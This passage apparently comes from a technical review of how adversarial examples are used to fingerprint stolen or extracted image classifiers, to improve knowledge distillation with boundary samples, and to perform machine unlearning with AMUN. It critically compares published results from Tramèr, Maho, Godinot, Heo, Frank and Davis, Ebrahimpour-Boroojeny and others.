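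The finished fingerprints worked well against extraction on CINIC. Copies made by three published extraction methods gave the stored label on 97% to 99.5% of the points. Networks retrained on the original's answers did so on at least 91%, and fine-tuned or adversarially trained copies on at least 98%. Unrelated networks matched on up to 68%, so a threshold can still separate them from the copies. The gap is smaller on the ImageNet subset, where the lowest match rate for an extracted copy was 76% and the highest for an unrelated network was 64%. Lukas and colleagues report these rates only for their own fingerprints, so they compare attacks by how well the examples transfer, but not by how well the resulting fingerprints identify copies.

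### How far apart two boundaries lie

Whether a point transfers depends on where the second model's boundary lies along the same line. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far an input must move in a chosen direction before each of two models changes its label. They called the difference between these distances the inter-boundary distance. If each model changes its label only once along the line, a point fools both models when it lies beyond both crossings. A fingerprint needs a point beyond the crossings of the original and its copies, but short of the crossings of unrelated models.

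On MNIST digits, the boundary of a fully connected network lay 1.64 away on average in the direction of an L2 version of FGSM, and the gap between its boundary and that of a second network was 0.32. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had undergone adversarial training. The attack moved each image by 5, so it usually went well past both boundaries. This is good for fooling an unknown model but bad for fingerprinting, because an example that crosses both boundaries doesn't distinguish the models. For most pairs of models, the gap was also smaller than the distance to the boundary in the directions of the nearest test image of another class and a random point.

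Lowering the depth can make a point more selective, but sometimes no depth works. The two-dimensional classifier from the first section gives the label B where 3a + 4b is below 5. Suppose a copy has the same boundary shifted slightly, with label B where 3a + 4b is below 4.5, and an unrelated model has label B where 4a + 3b is below 5. All three label the starting input (3, 4) as A. The table shows their labels for four probes.

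| Probe | Original | Copy | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, (0.55, 0.74) | B | A | B |
| CW with κ = 8, (−0.36, −0.48) | B | B | B |
| FGSM with ε = 4, (−1, 0) | B | B | B |
| Change b only, (3, −1.5) | B | B | A |

DeepFool's point is the worst possible fingerprint because it matches the unrelated model and misses the copy. A point farther past the original's boundary can match the copy too, but it still matches the unrelated model, whose boundary comes before the original's on both the straight route that DeepFool and CW take and FGSM's diagonal. The last probe separates the models because it takes a longer route, on which the unrelated model's boundary is farther away. The standard attacks don't search for such a route because they don't use the unrelated model.

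Real networks may offer many such routes. Tramèr and colleagues looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations of length 5 that each fooled a network. They used the fact that the squared cosines between a gradient and a set of perpendicular directions sum to at most one, so at most 1/α² directions can each have a cosine of α with the gradient. For the fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 directions per image, of which 25 also fooled the second network. For two convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only about two transferred.

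So about 13 of the 15 directions fooled only the network under attack. Fingerprinting needs this selectivity to avoid mistaking unrelated models for copies. Depth may again explain some of it, because steps of equal length end less far past the boundary along less favourable directions. The study also included no copies, so it can't show whether an extracted network would be fooled along the same 13 directions. Less direct routes to the boundary need not be much longer. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary grows most over the first few perpendicular directions, then more slowly.

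Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell threes from sevens, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added a pattern to two central pixels that only the quadratic model could use. Both models were still easy to fool, but adversarial examples for one no longer fooled the other. They also shifted images by the difference between the average three and the average seven, without using any model. This cut a linear model's accuracy from 98% to 39% and a convolutional network's from nearly 100% to 76%. Because such perturbations exploit the data, they cannot show that a model was copied, even if they reliably fool the original.

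### Fingerprinting with unmodified images

In *FBI*, Thibault Maho, Teddy Furon and Erwan Le Merrer use unperturbed images, so they don't have to search for a direction. They rely on the fact that even accurate classifiers make mistakes on difficult images, and that different classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

If the suspect must be one of a known list of models, the owner can work by elimination, each time choosing the image expected to leave the fewest candidates outside the suspected family. This took at most three images whenever it succeeded, and usually one. The more realistic case is a copy whose modification the owner has never seen. The owner then submits a fixed number of images and records for each one whether the suspect's top label is right. Let Y be the original's record of right and wrong answers and Z the suspect's. The distance between the models is

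D = 1 − I(Y, Z) / min( H(Y), H(Z) ),

where H, the entropy, measures how varied a record is, and I, the mutual information, how much one record reveals about the other. Identical records give 0 and independent ones give 1. The test images had no human labels, so the majority vote of the known models served as the right answer.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer tested this on 35 public ImageNet classifiers and their modified versions, 1,081 models in all. No modified version had lost more than 15% of the original's accuracy. A method's detection rate is the share of copies it flags when its threshold wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. With 100 queries, the detection rate was 79.4% for images chosen at random, 91.1% for a selection in which the original misclassified 70% of the images, 95.2% for the images on which the known models disagreed most, and 66.9% for IPGuard. With 200 queries, the three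 image selections reached between 91.5% and 97.6%, and IPGuard reached 72.7%.

The averages hide large differences between modifications. The table gives detection rates in per cent for 100 queries.

| Modification | IPGuard | Random images | 70% misclassified | Most disputed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers fine-tuned | 0.5 | 85.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 92.3 | 91.4 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
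| Weights pruned in all layers | 72.7 | 69.5 | 89.5 | 93.7 |
| Weights pruned in last layer | 100 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Inputs compressed as JPEG | 100 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 98.8 |
| Fewer colour levels in inputs | 9.2 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 99.4 |
| Answers averaged over noisy inputs | 26.1 | 48.7 | 79.1 | 85.6 |

IPGuard did as well as the ordinary images or slightly better on copies with JPEG compression or a pruned last layer, and far worse on several others. It scored 0.5% on fully fine-tuned networks, which is hard to reconcile with its original tests, where such copies matched almost perfectly. One difference is that Maho, Furon and Le Merrer replaced CW with Boundary Projection, a low-distortion attack that takes only 50 iterations, and describe its performance as similar. If its points lay closer to the boundary than CW's, small shifts from fine-tuning would flip their labels. The fine-tuning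 may also have been heavier. The test compares ordinary images with only one version of IPGuard, and nobody reran it with CW at a suitable depth.

Ordinary images are also harder to block. A suspect model's operator could reject queries that lie suspiciously close to a decision boundary, but would have more trouble rejecting photographs. Unlike adversarial examples, though, ordinary images can't fingerprint a classifier with almost perfect accuracy, because it makes too few mistakes. *FBI* also leaves out extraction because it assumes that the thief lacks the resources to train a new network.

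### Separating the queries from the rest of the method

A fingerprint can fail because of its queries or because of what the owner does with the answers. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) divides every fingerprinting scheme into the three parts named in its title. The queries are the inputs, which may be random images, adversarial examples, misclassified images or variations on an image. The representation is how the owner stores the answers, such as a list of labels or a table of similarities between answers. Detection is the step of deciding from two models' representations whether one is a copy of the other, usually by comparing the distance between them with a threshold.

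One result in *FBI* shows why the division is useful. Its detection rate fell to 0.1% when the original model misclassified all 100 images. The problem was the comparison, not the images. If answers are recorded only as right or wrong and the original gets every one wrong, its record is the same for every image and gives no information about the suspect's. Comparing the wrong labels themselves avoids this problem.

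That comparison is the simple baseline that Godinot and colleagues propose. They call it the Anna Karenina heuristic, or AKH, after Tolstoy's remark that unhappy families are each unhappy in their own way. The owner picks an image that the original misclassifies and flags the suspect if it returns the same wrong label. An identical copy always does, so the test never misses one. For a different model, let δ be the share of all images on which the two models disagree, α the original's accuracy and α′ the suspect's. Then the probability of correctly clearing the suspect with one image is at least

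(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α).

The bound follows from splitting the disagreements by whether the original is right. When the models disagree on an image that the original gets right, the suspect must be wrong, which happens on at most 1 − α′ of all images. The remaining disagreements fall among the original's mistakes, which make up 1 − α of all images. If the original is 90% accurate, the suspect is 92% accurate and they disagree on 12% of images, the bound is (0.12 − 0.08)/0.10, so an image the original gets wrong would clear the suspect at least 40% of the time, compared with 12% for a random image.

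The test never misses an exact copy, but its guarantee doesn't cover modified copies, and the bound is zero or negative if the models disagree too rarely. Godinot and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over several images to reduce errors. The vote protects an unrelated model from being mistaken for a copy only if that model disagrees with the original on more than half of the original's mistakes. Otherwise the owner has to require a higher share of matches.

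Godinot and colleagues tested the baseline, AKH, on two existing benchmarks: ModelReuse, which has separate sets of flower and dog photographs, and SACBench, which uses CIFAR-10. AKH beat the best published fingerprint on the flowers and roughly equalled it on the dogs and on SACBench. The next table breaks the results down by type of copy, at 100 queries and a 5% false-alarm rate. ModelDiff also uses adversarial examples, while SAC uses misclassified images but compares the answers with one another.

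| Type of copy | IPGuard | ModelDiff | Random images | SAC | AKH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transferred to a new dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Extracted from probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Extracted from labels | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial extraction from labels | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

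Adversarial examples are slightly better than misclassified images at identifying pruned copies, but much worse at identifying extracted ones. IPGuard's 0.02 in the last row is below the false-alarm rate, so its fingerprints matched these copies less often than they matched unrelated models. A plausible explanation is that an extracted network learns from the original's answers to ordinary images, including its mistakes, but nothing in its training constrains the boundary around a perturbed image.

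Godinot and colleagues also changed IPGuard's starting images without changing its attack. When it started from images that the original model misclassified, its detection rate on ModelReuse rose by about ten percentage points. Yang and colleagues instead started from images that the original labeled correctly by a wide margin, for a similar reason. Independent models tend to label an easy image correctly and keep that label after a small perturbation, but they often disagree with the original on an image it misclassifies, even before any perturbation.

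### Easy benchmarks and missing comparisons

All six fingerprints that Godinot and colleagues tested, including the one that used random images, recognised every identical and every fine-tuned copy, so a benchmark made only of such copies would rank the methods by chance. Godinot and colleagues regard detecting a slightly altered copy and detecting an extracted one as different problems, and an average over both depends mostly on how many of each the benchmark contains. Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries.

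SACBench is also biased in favour of misclassified images. For every pair of models, Godinot and colleagues measured how often the suspect disagreed with the original on the original's mistakes, which is the quantity AKH relies on. Copies and unrelated models had clearly different values on SACBench but overlapped a great deal on ModelReuse. The adversarial extraction results come only from SACBench, so supporters of adversarial examples could reasonably ask for a second benchmark before accepting a gap as large as 0.02 against 0.92. The two studies that favour ordinary images also share an author, Le Merrer.

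Fine-tuned copies are not always easy to recognise. IPGuard recognised all of them in this study but only 0.5% of the fully fine-tuned ones in *FBI*, and the recognition rate for Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned copies was in between. "Fine-tuning" evidently covers anything from a few small updates to long retraining, so a claim that a fingerprint survives it should include the amount of training.

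These tests did not compare the best adversarial fingerprints for detecting extracted copies with the best ordinary images. Godinot and colleagues list the conferrable method in their survey but reimplemented four others, IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and ZestOfLIME, none of which optimises against a set of known copies. Conferrable examples matched at least 91% of the time on extracted CINIC copies, which suggests that adversarial examples can survive extraction if they are designed to. However, they require dozens of extra networks, while AKH needs only a labelled test set and some unrelated models to set the threshold.

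Work from 2026 has moved towards using known copies to select probes rather than developing new attacks. Geng and colleagues score each group of probes by the difference between its average matching rates on copies and on unrelated models, divided by the typical spread of those rates. This score has the same aim as conferrability, but it filters the probes after the attack instead of steering the attack. Geng and colleagues also describe AKH as a method that makes adversarial examples from misclassified images, whereas Godinot and colleagues defined it without any perturbation, so results reported for AKH may refer to two different methods. Neither Geng and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report replacing one standard attack with another.

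## Training a smaller model on boundary samples

Knowledge distillation resembles model extraction, but the model's owner carries it out. The owner trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher, because the small network needs less computation to run. The student usually learns from the teacher's class probabilities as well as the correct labels, because the probabilities also show which wrong classes the teacher rates as more likely than others. To raise the small probabilities, researchers divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. The downstream result is the student's accuracy on test images.

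### Why points near the boundary might teach more

Heo and colleagues reason that a student does worse than its teacher because its decision boundary is in a worse place, and that points near the teacher's boundary correct this better than distant ones. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, prove a version of this for logistic regression, a classifier with linear logits. Suppose the teacher gives one of two classes the probability p at a point x, and the student sees a label drawn with that probability. The information that this label carries about the model's weights (the Fisher information) is

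p(1 − p) · xxᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 on the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, it is 0.24 at DeepFool's end point, 0.0003 at the FGSM point with ε = 4, and about two billionths at the starting input. By this measure, depth should matter a great deal.

But in distillation the student sees the teacher's probabilities. Each probability gives the value of g at that point, so in the example any three probes that are not on one line would determine the teacher exactly, even if none were near the boundary. Hamman and colleagues also found that boundary points helped much less when they removed the teacher's probabilities and left only labels, which is the case closest to their theorem. So the theorem probably isn't the main reason boundary points help.

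Their second theorem applies to any two continuous classifiers. It uses pairs of points on opposite sides of the teacher's boundary. Suppose that the points in each pair are at most ℓ apart, that the student agrees with the teacher at both points, and that every point on either boundary is within r of a place where the segment joining some pair crosses that boundary. Both boundaries must cross each of these segments, so their crossings on it are at most ℓ apart. Every point on either boundary is therefore within ℓ + r of the other boundary.

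The attack affects this bound only through ℓ and r, and ℓ is easy to reduce. In the example, DeepFool's end point is 4.08 from the original input, and FGSM's is 5.66 from it. PGD with a step of 1 crosses the boundary as it moves from (1, 2) to (0, 1), which are only 1.41 apart. Pairing the points just before and after the crossing therefore gives a closer pair than pairing the original input with the end point of a perfect attack, and bisection can bring the pair closer still. r depends on how well the pairs cover the boundary, and so largely on the choice of starting images and target classes. The bound also assumes that the student agrees with the teacher, which is doubtful because a small network may be unable to.

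### Boundary supporting samples

Heo and colleagues call their probes boundary supporting samples. For an image of class b and a target class k, they define

L(x) = f_b(x) − f_k(x),

which is zero where the two logits tie and negative once the target leads. They then move the image repeatedly by

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η · (L(xᵢ) + ε) · ∇L(xᵢ) / ‖∇L(xᵢ)‖.

The probe moves in the direction that DeepFool would take towards class k. Without the small constant ε, it would approach the boundary in ever shorter steps and never cross it. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the score in the example falls from 20 to 9.75, 4.63, 2.06, 0.78, 0.14 and finally −0.18, which is 0.04 units past the boundary. The method works only if η times the slope is below 1. Heo and colleagues used η = 0.3 for their networks. In the example, where the slope is 5, that value would put the first step more than two units past the boundary.

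The search succeeds when L changes from positive to negative. It fails if a third class scores highest or if L is still positive after ten steps. Heo and colleagues start from at most 64 of the 256 images in each training batch. They use only images that both networks label correctly, and prefer those on which the networks' probabilities differ most. They choose the target class at random, giving more weight to classes to which the teacher assigns a higher probability.

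The student then minimises

classification loss + α · distillation loss + β · boundary loss.

The classification loss compares the student's output with the correct label. The distillation loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's on ordinary images, at a temperature of 3, and the boundary loss does the same on the boundary supporting samples. Heo and colleagues reduce the boundary loss's weight, β, from 2 to zero over the first three quarters of training because they found that keeping this loss until the end lowered accuracy.

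### Swapping the attack

Heo and colleagues tested whether their own attack was necessary by replacing it and keeping the rest of the method. The teacher was a 26-layer network with 92.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the student was an 8-layer network that reached 86.02% without a teacher. Each accuracy in the table is the mean of ten training runs. The last column gives the gain over ordinary distillation as the number of additional images classified correctly, out of 10,000 in the test set.

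| Samples for the boundary loss | Student accuracy | Extra images correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary distillation) | 86.66% | – |
| Random noise | 86.73% | 7 |
| L2 minimisation of L | 86.94% | 28 |
| DeepFool | 86.95% | 29 |
| FGSM | 87.06% | 40 |
| Boundary supporting samples | 87.32% | 66 |

The three standard gradient-based variants differ by 0.12 percentage points, or 12 test images, and FGSM is ahead of DeepFool. Heo and colleagues describe the three improvements as similar. Their own samples improve on the best of the three by another 0.26 points.

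Heo and colleagues report no spread between runs, so the smaller gaps are hard to interpret. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which is plausible for such networks, the difference between two ten-run means would have a standard error of about 0.09. The gap between DeepFool and FGSM could then easily be chance, and DeepFool's true advantage is unlikely to be more than a tenth of a point. The gain from random noise could also easily be chance, although Heo and colleagues count noise as beneficial. The 0.26-point advantage would be nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. The experiment can't show that the standard attacks are equally good, but it doesn't support the idea that the student learns more from a more precise attack.

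Choices unrelated to the attack's precision affected accuracy about as much as the choice of attack did. The boundary supporting samples gave 87.08% with target classes drawn uniformly at random, 87.10% with starting images chosen at random, and 87.18% with all images used as starting points. Drawing target classes at random thus lowered accuracy by 0.24 points and would cut the purpose-built attack's lead over FGSM to 0.02 points.

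This suggests another explanation for the lead. Heo and colleagues don't say whether they aimed FGSM and DeepFool, which usually have no fixed target, at the sampled classes. If they did not, the comparison changed the target classes along with the attack, and the targets alone could account for nearly all of the difference. They also don't give FGSM's step size, so we can't tell how deep its samples were. They did not test Carlini-Wagner, though L2 minimisation is related to it.

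Boundary supporting samples helped little on larger datasets, so the choice of attack could make little difference there. They added 0.26 points on ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and 0.64 points on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, the gain grew as Heo and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its full size.

### Pairs of points without the original data

When the teacher's training images are private or lost, one option is to generate new ones. *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) steers generated images to where the teacher and student give the same label but their probabilities differ as much as possible. This pulls the images towards the boundary without a separate attack. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) treats data-free adversarial distillation as a separate field from adversarial distillation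 for making the student robust.

In *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Using Adversarially Perturbed OpenGL Shader Images*, Frank and Davis (2023) instead start from abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs. They push each pattern towards a target class with iterative FGSM and keep the last point before the boundary and the first point past it. They also move a copy of each point one step deeper into its own class. A limit of 0.95 on the highest class probability keeps the original pair fairly close to the boundary.

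Frank and Davis varied the attack on CIFAR-10, with a teacher at 96.21% accuracy, and reported means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Variant | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 94.12 ± 0.05% |
| Random start, as in PGD | 91.62 ± 0.70% |
| No attack | 93.07 ± 0.27% |
| Without the points before the crossing | 93.10 ± 0.17% |
| Without the deeper copies | 93.01 ± 0.11% |
| No limit on the highest probability | 94.04 ± 0.15% |
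| Radius of 6 instead of 10 | 94.15 ± 0.17% |
| Radius of 14 instead of 10 | 94.12 ± 0.22% |

Changing the attack mattered here. Adding PGD's random start lowered the result by 2.5 points, leaving it worse than with no attack at all. Frank and Davis observed that the initial random noise pushed most patterns into a few classes, so the attack probably explored only the boundaries between those classes and the targets. In terms of the second theorem, the pairs could still be short, but they covered the boundary badly. A random start might do less harm with photographs, which the teacher classifies more firmly than abstract patterns.

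Changing the radius or removing the probability limit made almost no difference. Removing the near side of each pair lowered the score by about one point, as much as removing the whole attack, which supports keeping both sides. Part of that drop may have come from having fewer samples to train on.

Coverage also explains when boundary pairs help. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) used the same kind of attack on several image sets, again with a CIFAR-10 teacher. The attack changed accuracy from 95.98% to 95.94% for students trained on the original images, from 94.02% to 94.54% for those trained on the abstract patterns, and from 11.39% to 88.14% for those trained on photographs of aircraft. The teacher had put nearly all the aircraft photographs into a few classes, and the attack moved them into the others.

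This student had little left to gain on the original images because it already beat its teacher, which had 95.48% accuracy, and had trained with much stronger image augmentation. That explains the lack of improvement, which seems to conflict with Heo and colleagues' results. An attack also can't make every dataset suitable for training the student. When the teacher recognised aircraft models and the student trained on satellite photographs, the attack raised accuracy only from 7.17% to 10.74%.

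### Text and language models

Recent work on text replaces gradient attacks with rewriting. Hamman and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flip a sentence's label with as few changes as possible, such as replacing "loved" with "hated" in a film review, then checked that the teacher's label had changed. Unlike an adversarial image, the rewritten sentence usually has a new correct label, so it also serves as an ordinary training example. The student reached 83.5% accuracy when trained on eight film reviews, four of them rewritten, compared with 71.4% for eight originals. With 512 texts, the accuracies were nearly equal (91.3% against 91.7%).

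They varied the prompt that produced the rewrites but did not compare gradient attacks. Accuracy changed little from prompt to prompt and stayed above that of ordinary distillation. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o doesn't necessarily find the closest sentence with the other label, so the students benefited from probes that may not have been the closest possible.

However, *Medium-Difficulty Samples Constitute Smoothed Decision Boundary for Knowledge Distillation on Pruned Datasets*, a paper on choosing which training images to keep, reports that hard examples near the teacher's boundary can push a small student's boundary further out of place, and that examples of medium difficulty work better. The second theorem requires the student to agree with the teacher at every point, which the student can't do in this case.

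Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, found something similar in language models that answer questions about a passage. They sorted examples by the average gap between the teacher's two highest log-probabilities for each word or word fragment of the answer, and trained students on 100 examples at a time. Students trained on the third with the smallest gaps gave exactly the right answer 56.94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the other two thirds.

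Kehelella and Dutta then paired small-gap examples with rewritten passages that supported a different answer. For students from the T5 model family, this raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 66.42 to 69.27. But the baseline used only small-gap examples, which their own test had found to be the worst kind. With the pairs, exact matches reached 62.93% for 64 examples and 59.67% for 128, still below the figure of about 67% for 100 ordinary examples with larger gaps. The pairs made up for some of the harm from a poor choice of examples, but choosing easier examples seems to have worked better.

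## Removing training data from a model

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company erase their data. Deleting a photograph from a database doesn't remove what a classifier learned from it, so machine unlearning tries to remove that as well. The sure way is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, but this is slow. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining a CIFAR-100 network without one class took 82 minutes, compared with eight and a half for the paper's own method. Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead, and researchers judge them by how closely the result resembles the retrained model.

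A model retrained without a random subset of its training images still classifies most of those images correctly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 without a random tenth of the training images. It labelled 94.49% of the removed images correctly, about the same as its 94.33% on test images, but with less confidence than it had on the images it was trained on. An unlearning method that makes a model mislabel the removed images therefore changes its predictions more than retraining would. If a whole class is removed, however, the retrained model never learns that class, so its accuracy on it should be zero.

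### How AMUN uses adversarial examples

AMUN (adversarial machine unlearning) is meant to lower the model's confidence around each image to be forgotten without changing the decision boundary elsewhere. For each image, it runs 50 steps of PGD in the L2 norm (PGD-50) within a small radius. If the model's label doesn't change, it doubles the radius and repeats the attack. It then fine-tunes the model on the adversarial examples, labeled with the model's wrong predictions. The fine-tuning set also contains the images to be forgotten with their correct labels and, if the owner still has it, the remaining training data.

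Doubling the radius makes the search fairly coarse. In the two-dimensional example, where the margin is 4, an initial radius of 0.6 grows to 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8. PGD uses the full radius and ends 0.8 beyond the boundary. In the worst case, it moves the point almost twice as far as necessary. Bisection would bring the point back toward the boundary.

In *Not All Wrong is Bad*, the version of the AMUN paper published at the ICML conference, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) argue that using the closest adversarial examples keeps the changes local. Other training images are much farther away, so the network can fit the new point by bending its boundary near the forgotten image. A simple inequality shows why this should also lower its confidence there. Let g be the logit of the correct class minus that of the adversarial label, and suppose that g changes by at most s per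 unit of distance. For an image x and an adversarial example x′ at a distance δ,

g(x) − g(x′) ≤ sδ.

Fine-tuning pushes g(x′) further below zero. If g(x) and g(x′) already differ by nearly sδ, g(x) has to fall too, unless the network becomes steeper. If they differ by much less than sδ, the network can become confident at both points and forget little.

In the example, s is 5. DeepFool's point is 4.08 from the start, so the two scores can differ by at most 20.4, and they do (20 and −0.4). The difference for the FGSM point with ε = 4 is only 0.3 below its limit. But the point reached by changing only b, (3, −1.5), is 5.5 away and has a score of −2, so the difference is 22, which is 5.5 below the limit of 27.5. By this argument, a direct route matters more than a short distance, and FGSM does badly only if its route is much less direct than it is here.

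Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also prove a bound on the model's parameters. It covers one forgotten image and one gradient step, and assumes that the loss is convex and smooth in the parameters and that training brings it almost to zero. Write θₒ, θ′ and θᵤ for the parameters of the original, fine-tuned and retrained models, and ℓₒ, ℓ′ and ℓᵤ for their losses. Then

‖θ′ − θᵤ‖² ≤ ‖θₒ − θᵤ‖² + (2/β)(Lδ − C),

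C = ℓₒ(x′, y) + ℓ′(x′, y′) − ℓᵤ(x, y) − ℓᵤ(x′, y′),

where y is the correct label, y′ the adversarial one, β the smoothness constant, and L the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. In the thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) draws two factors from this analysis: how steep the model is, and how well the adversarial examples transfer to the retrained model.

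The bound depends less on the distance δ than it appears to, because a point deeper in the wrong class has a higher loss ℓₒ(x′, y), which offsets the larger Lδ. Since that loss can't rise by more than Lδ, the bound guarantees progress only if ℓ′(x′, y′) is larger than ℓᵤ(x′, y′). This is unlikely, because the fine-tuned model would have to fit the wrong label less well than the retrained model, even though only the fine-tuned model was trained on that label. Networks also don't satisfy the theorem's convexity assumption, so the theorem is more useful as a list of relevant factors than as a guarantee.

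### Replacing PGD with FGSM

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues score an unlearned model by comparing it with the retrained one on four percentages: accuracy on the forgotten images, the remaining training images and the test images, and a membership inference score. The membership inference score measures how well a test can distinguish forgotten images from images the model was not trained on, with 50 meaning chance. The average gap is the mean absolute difference over the four percentages, so lower is better. When AMUN removed a tenth of CIFAR-10 with the remaining data available, the differences were 0.96, 0.43, 0.88 and 0.18 points, an average gap of about 0.6.

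They then replaced PGD-50 with a variant of FGSM. This variant computes one gradient and moves along its sign in steps until the label changes. If the label hasn't changed after a few steps, it adds a small random perturbation and starts again with a new gradient. They retuned the fine-tuning settings for the new points so that PGD wouldn't have an advantage just because the original settings suited it. The table gives the average gaps for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and two other results for comparison.

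| Method | Forget 10%, remaining data available | Forget 50%, remaining data available | Forget 10%, no remaining data | Forget 50%, no remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMUN with PGD-50 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1.94 | 2.51 |
| AMUN with the FGSM variant | 0.92 | 1.81 | 3.46 | 3.29 |
| AMUN with another model's PGD points | 1.57 | 1.15 | 3.07 | 6.70 |
| Best earlier method | 1.44 | 1.36 | 4.11 | 4.29 |

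(The paper's caption for the FGSM comparison gives the default attack as PGD-10, while the text says PGD-50. The PGD figures are identical to the main results, so PGD-50 is probably right.)

PGD did better in all four settings. FGSM's gap was 1.3 to 1.8 times as large as PGD's in three of them and more than five times as large in the fourth, where the method had to remove half of the data from the model and could still use the rest. FGSM's result in the fourth setting also varied the most between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.77, compared with 0.03 for PGD.

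Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues write that AMUN still outperforms earlier methods with the weaker attack. This is true in three of the four settings, but in the other, AMUN's 1.81 is worse than SalUn's 1.36. SalUn fine-tunes on random wrong labels and changes only the weights most relevant to the forgotten images. It is the best earlier method in the first three columns, and plain random labelling is the best in the last.

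The earlier methods are also easy to beat when the remaining data is unavailable. SalUn's model still labelled every forgotten image correctly, and its membership score was 61. Its average gap when forgetting 10% of the training data was 4.11, not much better than the gap of roughly 5 that an unchanged model would have.

FGSM kept more test accuracy than PGD in three of the four settings: 93.87% against 93.45% when forgetting 10% with the remaining data, 92.14% against 91.67% when forgetting 10% without it, and 90.12% against 89.43% when forgetting half without it. But FGSM was worse at forgetting. Its membership score after forgetting 10% without the remaining data was 56.58, compared with 52.24 for PGD. The inequality above predicts this pattern, since a network with enough capacity to fit both points need not lower its confidence much at the original image.

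The exception is again the setting where half the data is forgotten and the rest is available. There, test accuracy fell to 89.41% with FGSM, compared with 92.39% with PGD and 91.85% for the retrained model. The membership score was only 0.92 points from the retrained model's, so most of the gap came from lost accuracy. Distance alone doesn't easily explain this loss, and the wide spread between runs suggests that fine-tuning sometimes went wrong.

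Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute FGSM's worse results mainly to distance, because its adversarial examples were closer to the original images than PGD's for under 4% of the images. But replacing PGD with FGSM changed the norm as well as the number of steps. PGD worked in L2, while FGSM followed the sign of the gradient, which gives a longer L2 path even to a flat boundary, by about a quarter if the gradient is Gaussian. Running FGSM along the gradient itself would have separated the effect of the norm from that of the number of steps. Bisecting both sets of examples back to the boundary would have shown whether their depth past it mattered.

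Another of their experiments suggests that absolute distance isn't decisive. They ran AMUN on networks whose layers they constrained so that the output could change only slowly with the input. More than 97% of the adversarial examples were farther from their images than in ordinary networks. Yet without using the remaining data, AMUN reached a membership score of 49.55 after forgetting 10% of the training data, compared with 49.95 for a retrained network. This fits the inequality, in which a smaller s offsets a larger δ. The support is only modest, though, because these smoother networks had less to forget, and even a retrained one showed little difference between its training images and the rest.

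The average gap also depends on the membership test. When AMUN was used to remove half the data with the rest available, the gap was 0.33 with the stronger test and 1.37 with an older one. That increase is about 70% as large as the increase from switching to FGSM in the same setting.

### Changing the point or the label

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also kept the fine-tuning fixed and replaced the adversarial examples or their labels with the alternatives listed in the table. AMUN's own pairs are the only ones whose labels always match what the model already predicts.

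| Point | Label used in fine-tuning | Does the model already give it this label? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Its adversarial label | Yes |
| Adversarial example | Another wrong label, chosen at random | No |
| Random point at the same distance | The adversarial label | Rarely |
| Original image | The adversarial label | No |
| Original image | Another wrong label, chosen at random | No |

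The four replacements reduced test accuracy much more than AMUN's pairs did, especially when fine-tuning left out the remaining data. Fine-tuning on AMUN's points alone left the network fairly accurate, even though all of them are mislabelled by human standards. The model already assigns them those labels, so fitting them requires no large change. An original image with a wrong label, however, contradicts what the model has learned about that image and others like it.

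The pairing of point and label matters more than the choice of attack for preserving test accuracy. Accuracy was no lower with FGSM's points than with PGD's in three of four settings, but it was lower with all of the mismatched pairs. The experiments tracked only test accuracy over 20 epochs of fine-tuning, so they don't show how much worse the average gap would be. The random points also don't represent a poor attack, because most of them remain in the original class.

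Another test used adversarial examples from separately trained networks with the same architecture. This could save a model's owner computation, since examples made for one model could be reused for others. The borrowed examples (third row of the first table) did worse than FGSM's in two settings and better in the other two, but their worst result, 6.70, was far worse than any of FGSM's. It was also worse than random labelling's 4.29, which contradicts the paper's statement that borrowed examples beat all earlier methods when the remaining data is unavailable.

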